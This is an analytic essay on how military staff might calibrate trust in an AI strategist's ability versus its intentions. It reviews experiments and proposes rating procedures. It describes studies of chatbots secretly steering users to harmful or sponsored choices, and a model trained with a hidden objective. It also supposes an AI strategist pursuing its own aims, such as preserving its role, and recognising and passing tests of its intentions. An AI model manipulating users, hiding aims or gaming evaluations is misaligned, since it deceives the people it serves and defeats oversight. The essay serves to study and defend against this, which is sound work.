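The overall evidence gives limited support to many designers' hope that people will catch an AI's mistakes if it explains its advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies of explainable AI (XAI), which gives some account of how it reached an output. People performed better with XAI than with no support, but explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the modest average gain may be an overestimate.

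Explanations can raise a calibration score without making people better at spotting mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared participants who received AI advice with an explanation in ordinary language to participants who received the advice alone. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by the kind of data behind it. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

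The researchers found no sign that explanations affected people's willingness to follow correct and incorrect advice differently. An explanation that makes people somewhat more willing to follow any advice will improve their score if most of the advice is right, but it won't help them when the advice is wrong.

Some explanations increase reliance on wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations based on similar examples were more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one than people who saw no explanation. Their relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval), so the size of the harm is very uncertain. The same explanations also raised relative AI reliance, the tendency to drop a wrong answer for the AI's right one, compared with explanations that pointed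 to features of the case. They therefore made people easier to persuade whether the AI was right or wrong.

Long explanations can also mislead. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A staff officer who receives ten pages of reasoning with an AI strategist's plan may feel that somebody has already examined the plan thoroughly.

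Explanations seem to help most when people can check them. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five earlier studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from a quiz question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. An AI strategist could point to the bridge that limits a convoy's weight, and an officer could look it up. A claim that the enemy's government will back down after a week is much harder to check, although the whole plan may depend on it.

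### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who have to commit to an answer before seeing advice may judge that advice more carefully. This requirement is an example of what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, which is any device that interrupts automatic acceptance. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, and *AI Watchdog* describes it as more reliable than explanations for one-off decisions.

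*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods did worst with people who had a low need for cognition, psychologists' term for the enjoyment of effortful thinking.

Experts can move a long way towards an AI's answer even after forming their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment alone and then another with AI advice. On average, they moved 51 percent of the distance from their first assessment to the AI's. Moving about halfway is sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, so the figure alone does not show overtrust. But they gave the advice more weight under time pressure, which is also when commanders would be most tempted to use an AI strategist.

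A commander could apply the method by sketching a plan before opening the system's proposal. This would reveal disagreements the commander might otherwise miss, but it would give up much of the speed the software showed in the Nellis trial.

Having people answer before they see the advice also makes the evidence on the other methods harder to interpret. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this so that researchers could calculate the two rates. If answering first makes people more careful, these studies may underestimate overtrust in ordinary use, where people often see the advice first. Nearly all of the studies also used laypeople, and few tracked how reliance changed over time.

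### Practice with known errors

The dot experiment showed that people can learn from practice when they find out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of learning in conversations, which are closer to how a leader would use an AI strategist. In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of the questions. About half discussed the questions with the AI, and the rest saw only a one-line hint.

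For the first four of these questions, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, while others never did.

| Students who discussed the questions with the AI | AI was right four times | AI was wrong four times |
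|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answers | 67% gave up their correct answer | 21% gave it up |
| Did not learn them | 38% gave it up | 48% gave it up |

Students who learned the right answers became much warier of an AI that had been wrong. Those who didn't learn them showed no reliable difference between the two AIs (38 and 48 percent are too close, given the group sizes). People therefore seem able to calibrate their trust in an AI's accuracy, but only if someone shows them the answers.

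The left-hand column is more troubling for a leader with a successful AI strategist. The AI had a perfect record in both rows, but it talked 67 percent of the students who could confirm that record out of something they knew, compared with 38 percent of those who could not. Feedback gave the first group an accurate picture of the AI's past answers, and the AI then exploited the resulting trust, much as Garbo exploited German confidence in his true reports. Their trust was reasonable after four right answers, but those answers could not show them that the AI would argue for whatever the researchers assigned.

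A good record also helped AI advisers more than human ones. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the adviser was either an AI or another participant, and everyone learned the right answers. On the last question, the AI persuaded participants 90 percent of the time after a perfect record and 55 percent after a mixed one. The figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently than humans. The human advisers also often argued badly even when they were right, so they may not have received credit for their correct answers.

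Practice mostly corrected trust downwards. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83 percent of first disagreements, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it when they see failures. A leader who sees only an AI strategist's successes in practice would therefore have little reason to lower that initial trust.

The students had nothing at stake, and officers responsible for lives might check more carefully. The researchers used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and more persuasive models could make the problem worse. Exercises could at least include plans with known faults, so that officers see the system fail and learn how it fails.

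### No answer key for intentions

All these methods compare a person's judgement with known correct answers. In the dot experiment, the answer was whether the AI had named the right colour. The closest equivalent for an AI strategist is whether its plans worked, but that record is incomplete because nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out. The record also contains no correct answers about the strategist's intentions, since a plan's success doesn't show why the system ranked it first.

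Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration assumes access to an oracle, an authority that can judge whether the AI's output is correct. They say trust calibration suits small-world problems, in which people know the possible states and outcomes, but researchers misapply it to large-world problems, in which people know the goals or possible situations only partly, or can't know them.

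Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool on distance, but distance was not all that mattered. Strategy in war is more like the hiker's problem than like counting dots, because leaders must also decide which losses are acceptable and what counts as victory.

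Benk and Sokol add that an AI can change its user's beliefs and preferences, and so change the standard by which the user judges it. Over two years, an AI strategist might persuade a leader to accept its view of what losses are tolerable. The leader would then find the AI's plans increasingly well aligned with the state's aims, even if the AI had not changed.

Better mathematics may not solve the problem. Benk and Sokol mention work that scores reliance against the choices of an ideally rational user, but point out that it assumes researchers already know how much each outcome is worth. With an AI strategist, the value of the outcomes may itself be in dispute.

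A stronger reply is that people often assess qualities they can't observe. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) compares judging a system's trustworthiness to assessing someone's personality or cognitive ability, neither of which has a true value that can be measured directly. Psychologists have still defined cognitive ability, refined the definition and built tests that measure it more or less reliably. Researchers might do the same for an AI's aims, but they would first have to build a standard, and a list of successful plans does not provide one.

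In the laboratory, researchers can check whether people judge an AI's intentions correctly because they write its instructions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, an interface that exposed an AI's manipulative tactics lowered average belief in its good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51. A leader using a purchased AI strategist can't make the same check without knowing what instructions it was given.

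A person can be perfectly calibrated about an AI adviser's ability and badly wrong about its benevolence. Suppose a commander expects 95 percent of an AI strategist's plans to work, and 95 percent do. The commander also expects faithful advice in 95 percent of cases where the AI's aims conflict with the state's, but the AI would give it in only 30 percent. If no such case has come up, nothing in the record will correct the second belief, and the usual calibration scores will not reveal the error.

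When people rate their trust in an AI, they may only be reporting how accurate they think it is. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), each participant rated 15 predictions by an AI. Their estimates of a prediction's accuracy correlated .87 with their trust in it and .91 with their ratings of its trustworthiness. A method that improves such ratings improves people's estimates of accuracy, but may not change their view of the system's aims.

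Jones and colleagues came closest to testing whether feedback on accuracy helps people judge intentions. In their first experiment, students who had learned the right answers rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. For the adviser that had been wrong four times, the ratings averaged 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, respectively. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong answers, and it could have given the right ones. The students knew it was unreliable but could not tell whether it was mistaken or misleading them on purpose.

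In the third experiment, students who received feedback also rated the AI with the good record as less deceptive than the one with the bad record, although both were instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. The ratings were partly fair, since the AI with the good record had argued for a false answer once and the other had done so five times, but they were a poor guide to what either would do next. Students who received no feedback also rated the AI that was always wrong as more deceptive, so the conversations themselves may have contained signs of deception.

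Successful calibration training could therefore make people more likely to mistake an AI's competence for benevolence, but none of these experiments trained people to judge an AI's accuracy and then measured whether they thought better of its aims. Training with an excellent system should make people surer of its ability, and people who think an AI able also tend to think it benevolent, as they did in the survey by Mao and colleagues. But training might also have the opposite effect, by teaching officers to see the system as a tool with particular strengths and faults. To find out, researchers could let two groups of officers use the same accurate system, give only one group feedback on its results, and ask both whose interests they think it serves.

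## Judging intentions separately from performance

Officers can learn how often an AI strategist is right by practicing on problems with known answers. Nobody has such answers about its aims, so officers have to infer its aims from other evidence. Schlicker and colleagues describe how this kind of inference works and where it goes wrong.

### Visible evidence about the wrong quality

In the trustworthiness assessment model, people judge how trustworthy a system is from cues such as reported accuracy, an explanation, a company's logo or a colleague's opinion. Their judgement is accurate only if the cues vary with the quality in question and people have access to them, notice them and give them the right weight.

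An AI strategist's record of victories can meet all four conditions as a cue to its ability. As a cue to its benevolence, the record is easy to find and hard to overlook, but it has little relevance however carefully the leader studies it, because a system with other aims would usually have won too. Almost any weight the leader gives it is therefore too much. The system's conduct when its interests conflicted with the state's would be far more relevant, but the leader may have no examples of it.

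People also rely on cues unrelated to a system's ability. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a humanlike manner, which often raises trust even though designers can add it to any system. A record of success is harder to discount than a humanlike manner because it is good evidence of ability, which is one part of trustworthiness.

The researchers imagine each person has a list of requirements for a trustworthy system. The person ticks a box if the system meets a requirement, crosses it out if it does not, and leaves it empty if unsure. After 200 good plans, a leader can reasonably tick the box for ability, but should still leave the box for benevolence empty if none of those plans tested the system's aims.

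People can also use someone else's verdict as a cue. This saves time, but the verdict reflects the requirements of whoever gave it. In the researchers' example, Alice and Bob both want a fair system, but Alice means equal treatment and Bob means that those who contribute more should receive more. If Bob relies on Alice's approval, he may accept a system that he would have rejected himself. A commander could make the same mistake by relying on a certificate of trustworthiness for an AI strategist if the issuing agency had tested only accuracy. The model is a theory that the researchers built partly from earlier experiments and have not tested as a whole.

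### Reducing the effect of success on ratings

Even when a staff has relevant evidence, knowing that a plan succeeded can change how officers remember and interpret that evidence. Psychologists have tried several ways to reduce this effect.

Simply asking people to recall what they saw does not work. *Removing performance cue effects in evaluative ratings* (Baltes, 1996) found that participants remembered more good behaviour after hearing a good report and more bad behaviour after hearing a bad one. Officers recalling how a winning AI strategist behaved would probably think mostly of examples in its favour.

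Baltes and Parker (2000), in *Reducing the Effects of Performance Expectations on Behavioral Ratings*, had more success with a structured version. As Moody describes it, participants saw the headings they would later use to rate a leader, then listed under each one the behaviour they had observed. This made their ratings depend less on what they had heard about performance. The headings may have prompted them to look for behaviour that did not fit their overall impression.

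The same researchers taught other participants about halo error by showing them ratings with and without it, and encouraging them to consider the leader's strengths and weaknesses instead of relying on an overall judgement. These participants rated less accurately than people with no training. Perhaps they learned to give different scores to different qualities, even where the leader deserved similar ones. An officer warned about halo error might lower a successful AI strategist's benevolence rating without any evidence, which is no better than raising it.

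Another method is to report only what one remembers in detail. In *Source-monitoring training*, Martell and Evans (2005) told 224 participants that a group had performed well or badly, then had them observe it. They encouraged some participants to rely on behaviour they recalled vividly and to disregard behaviour that merely felt familiar. According to Moody, these participants showed less bias, and in some cases none. An officer who believes that an AI strategist warned of a problem could likewise ask when it did so and in what words, and could often check the answer in the system's logs.

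In the six samples with some form of training, success raised ratings by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 in the 37 samples without training. The 95 percent confidence interval for the trained samples runs from −0.07 to 0.67, so training may have removed the effect or barely reduced it.

Group discussion has a mixed record of reducing bias in ratings. Moody describes a 2002 experiment by Martell and Leavitt in which raters discussed what they had seen and agreed on their answers, which eliminated the effect of performance information. In *The effects of group process on reducing bias in job evaluation*, neither majority voting nor consensus reduced the bias that came from knowing what a job paid, but explicit instructions about which information was relevant did. The two studies examined different biases, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A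 staff could use similar instructions by stating on its evaluation form that a victory is evidence about an AI strategist's aims only if a system with other aims would have been less likely to win.

These experiments were about leaders, work groups and jobs, and no participant had to judge what an AI was trying to achieve. Listing conduct under headings can direct officers to relevant events, but only if such events have occurred.

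### How little a conversation reveals

Experiments with hidden incentives suggest that officers may find it difficult to learn more about an AI strategist's aims by talking to it.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had four possible solutions, one good and three harmful. A neutral AI tried to help, a second secretly tried to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third did the same using a list of established psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

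| Result | Neutral AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the AI helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Found the AI helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of ulterior motives, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Mentioned signs of ulterior motives, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

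In a study by Sabour and colleagues, people making purchasing decisions switched to a harmful option about 60 percent of the time with either of two manipulative AIs, and roughly a third of the time with a neutral one. Giving one of the manipulative AIs a list of tactics made little difference to people's choices. Most people found the manipulative AIs helpful, and few mentioned a hidden motive. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more participants may have been suspicious. The choices were also hypothetical, and the AI was GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

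People did not do much better when the choice was real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 frequent readers choose a book. Among participants using an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

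Only 22.3 percent of the people who spoke to this chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were right about roughly 80 percent of the books they named as promoted. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer participants chose a sponsored book (40.7 percent), but only 14.6 percent reported bias. Most people apparently missed the bias because they never suspected the chatbot, so a staff has reason to ask explicitly what an AI strategist might be trying to achieve. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* offers a model for such a question. Before the researchers revealed the AI's incentive, participants described in their own words what it had been trying to do.

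Suspicion alone may not protect people from persuasion. In another version of the experiment, researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored." Even so, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than without the warning. Officers may similarly know that a vendor benefits from a plan and still find the AI's case for it convincing.

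Access to the underlying evidence seems to help judges assess an adviser's intentions. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), a judge without the source material rated an aligned adviser as more manipulative than misaligned ones, while judges who had the material or the correct answer did better. Officers assessing an AI strategist's motives would therefore need to see the intelligence it used and the options it rejected, as well as its argument.

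A system's own statements about its principles are weak evidence of its intentions. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in 15 dishes with help from an AI. Some received a plain explanation of each estimate. For others, the AI also said that it valued honesty and described its confidence, or that it valued transparency and described its method, or that it valued fairness and described possible bias in its data. The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a person correctly judged whether they or the AI was the better estimator and chose the better estimator's answer.

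Trust was appropriate in 55 percent of rounds with explanations about bias, compared with 42 percent with plain explanations. Explanations about honesty (43 percent) and transparency (41 percent) made almost no difference. But explanations about honesty raised the trust people reported by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. One participant said the AI deserved trust because it mostly talked about being honest and seemed honest.

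The AI was right and wrong in the same rounds in every version, so participants who heard about honesty had no better reason to trust its answers. Mehrotra and colleagues also measured trustworthiness by who came closer to the correct number of calories. Their results therefore show that explanations about integrity can help people judge accuracy, but not whether they help people judge integrity. A statement that officers can check, such as one that a forecast uses data from only one region, would be more useful than a declaration of honesty.

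### A procedure for the staff

A leader's staff could combine these findings with the logic of likelihood ratios. Experiments support only some of the steps, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Ask separate, specific questions about skill and intentions | Success affects reports of specific behaviour less than general ratings, but researchers have not tested this for an AI's aims |
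| List conduct under set headings before rating it | Reduced the effect of performance information in Baltes and Parker's study |
| Have different people rate skill and intentions | Proposal |
| Hide results from those who rate intentions | Proposal, based on evidence that results affect ratings |
| Accept "not tested" as an answer | Proposal, consistent with the empty boxes in the assessment model |
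| Give most weight to cases where other aims would have favoured a different plan | Follows from Bayes' rule, but no one has tested it with officers |

The staff would first list aims that the AI strategist might have instead of the state's, such as getting quick approval from commanders, promoting its maker's products, or preserving its own role. For each past case, officers would then ask which available option would have best served each aim. If the same plan would have best served all of these aims and the state's, the case is evidence only of skill.

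Suppose the system has produced 200 plans, and in only six cases would a system with a different aim have recommended a different option. In one, the best plan was to hand route planning back to human staff. In another, the vendor's drones would have done the job, but a cheaper system would have done it with fewer losses. The officers who rate intentions would receive those six cases. Their file would show the information the system had, the options it considered, its recommendation and the weaknesses it disclosed, but not whether the operation succeeded. The officers who rate skill would receive all 200 plans with their results.

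The questions about intentions should concern things officers can look up. Did the system report the weakness the staff later found? When it recommended its maker's product, did another option better meet the commander's criteria?

If the file contains no relevant cases, the officers should answer "not tested". If the form required a number, they would have to guess, and the system's reputation would probably influence the guess. Staff can use a "not tested" answer, which isn't a criticism of the system, to decide what kind of case to look for or construct next.

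The raters should reach their conclusions before they talk to one another. If the skill team first announces that the system is superb, its verdict will influence everyone else. The staff will find it hard to hide results from raters after a famous victory, so they may need outside raters or cases from little-known exercises. Six cases are very few, and officers may disagree about which plan was best for the state. If the system has an aim that nobody thought to write down, the staff may treat the case that best reveals it as ordinary.

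A capable adviser may also pass tests of intention, because more able systems are more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Anyone who combines ratings of intention and performance should therefore treat a passed intention test as weaker evidence of good intentions when the system is very able.

Past operations are useful because nobody designed them as tests, although a system waiting for higher stakes would also have behaved well in them. A failed test is informative however capable the system is, so the procedure is better at exposing bad advisers than at certifying good ones. Auditors can also look for evidence beyond the advice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and examined eight auditing techniques in a blind auditing game. It also cites researchers who warn against overconfidence in current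 methods of detecting deception.

### An average or the weakest factor

Separate ratings will do little good if the staff then averages them. Suppose officers rate two AI strategists out of 10 for ability, integrity and benevolence. System A is excellent at planning, but nobody has tested its benevolence. System B is a weaker planner with acceptable scores on all three.

| System | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence | Average of available scores | Weakest factor |
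|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before testing | 9 | 7 | Not tested | 8.0 | Not tested |
| A, after poor results in tests | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6.3 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |

Before testing, A has the higher average partly because its missing score doesn't count. After A does badly in the tests, its average equals B's, as if two extra points for ability made up for most of the missing benevolence. But ability doesn't compensate for bad aims, because it makes a system better at pursuing them. Perry avoided a weighted total because the benchmarks used different scales, but a ministry that put every score on one scale might be tempted to calculate a total.

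The alternative is to let the weakest factor limit the system's authority. A could draft plans for officers to rework line by line while its benevolence remains untested. Officers might approve B's plans after a short read when they could still reverse the decision. Neither system would be allowed to start an operation unprompted until it met a higher standard on all three factors. If A got better at planning, its drafts would be more useful, but it would not gain authority.

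This rule also has drawbacks. One mistaken low score can hold back a good system, and a 6 for ability is not equivalent to a 6 for benevolence. Setting a separate minimum for each factor and each task would be more sensible. A system that schedules fuel deliveries may need little evidence of benevolence if officers can easily see and correct its choices. Nobody has tested whether commanders who followed such a rule would make better decisions than those who used an average.

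The rule could also lead a state to withhold authority from a sound adviser, and Hill and Blair warn that this can lose a war. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders in the simulation hesitated over AI recommendations and questioned the system's logic, which slowed their decisions.

How much risk a leader should accept depends on the stakes and on how sure the leader is that the system shares the state's aims. Suppose giving the system more authority would bring a gain if it shares those aims and a loss if it does not. A leader who is 90 percent sure that it shares them should grant the authority if the loss would be less than nine times the gain, because the odds are nine to one in favor. At 97 percent, the loss could be up to about 32 times the gain. If the alternative is certain defeat, even a leader with serious doubts might reasonably take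 the risk.

This is a strong argument for testing a system's intentions in peacetime, when delay does little harm. In the meantime, the leader can use an untested system's plans as long as people check them. If an emergency leaves no time for checking, the leader may still decide to gamble, but the staff should record it as a gamble and leave the system's benevolence rating at "not tested". Otherwise, if the gamble succeeds, the leader may come to think that the system had earned the authority beforehand.

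### Agreement between independently built AIs

Hill and Blair propose a cross-check that would be faster. A recommendation would reach the commander only if several independently developed AIs agreed on it. They base the idea on field artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations of the firing data match within a set tolerance. If the AIs disagreed, people would investigate, much as gunners use their first missed shots to correct their aim. Hill and Blair report no trial of the proposal.

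The method should work well against independent errors. If two systems each recommend a bad plan 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will do so in only 1 percent of cases. With three systems the figure is 0.1 percent. The method can also expose aims that only one system has. If a vendor's AI favours the vendor's own drones, there is no reason to expect a competitor's AI to do the same, and the disagreement would prompt officers to look more closely.

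Adding more systems doesn't reduce the errors they all share. Suppose a common flaw, such as the same false intelligence, leads every system to recommend the same bad plan in 5 percent of cases. However many systems there were, they would still agree on a bad plan at least 5 percent of the time, and their agreement would make the commander more confident in it.

Shared aims would be just as hard to catch. A ministry might ask every developer for a system that wins quickly, or train every system on the ratings of the same group of officers. All the systems might then neglect the same losses. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues gave models from five developers the same instruction and found no significant differences in how often the models persuaded people to choose sponsored books. This shows that buying from different companies offers little protection if the customer gives all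 the systems the same wrong goal, but not that separately trained systems develop the same aims.

The artillery comparison has the same limit. Two crews who calculate the same firing data can be confident that the shells will land where they intend, but their agreement isn't evidence that anyone should shell that target. Officers could address this by checking the goals as well as the plans. One team might examine what each system had been told to optimise, while another looked for plans that a system with different priorities would have preferred.

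Requiring AIs to agree could also block the plans that Hill and Blair most want commanders to consider. If only one AI finds a brilliant and unconventional plan, the others will disagree and people will have to judge it, but Hill and Blair argue that people will struggle to understand such plans. Grant's march on Vicksburg might not have passed this test, since Sherman, an able general with independent judgement, thought it reckless.
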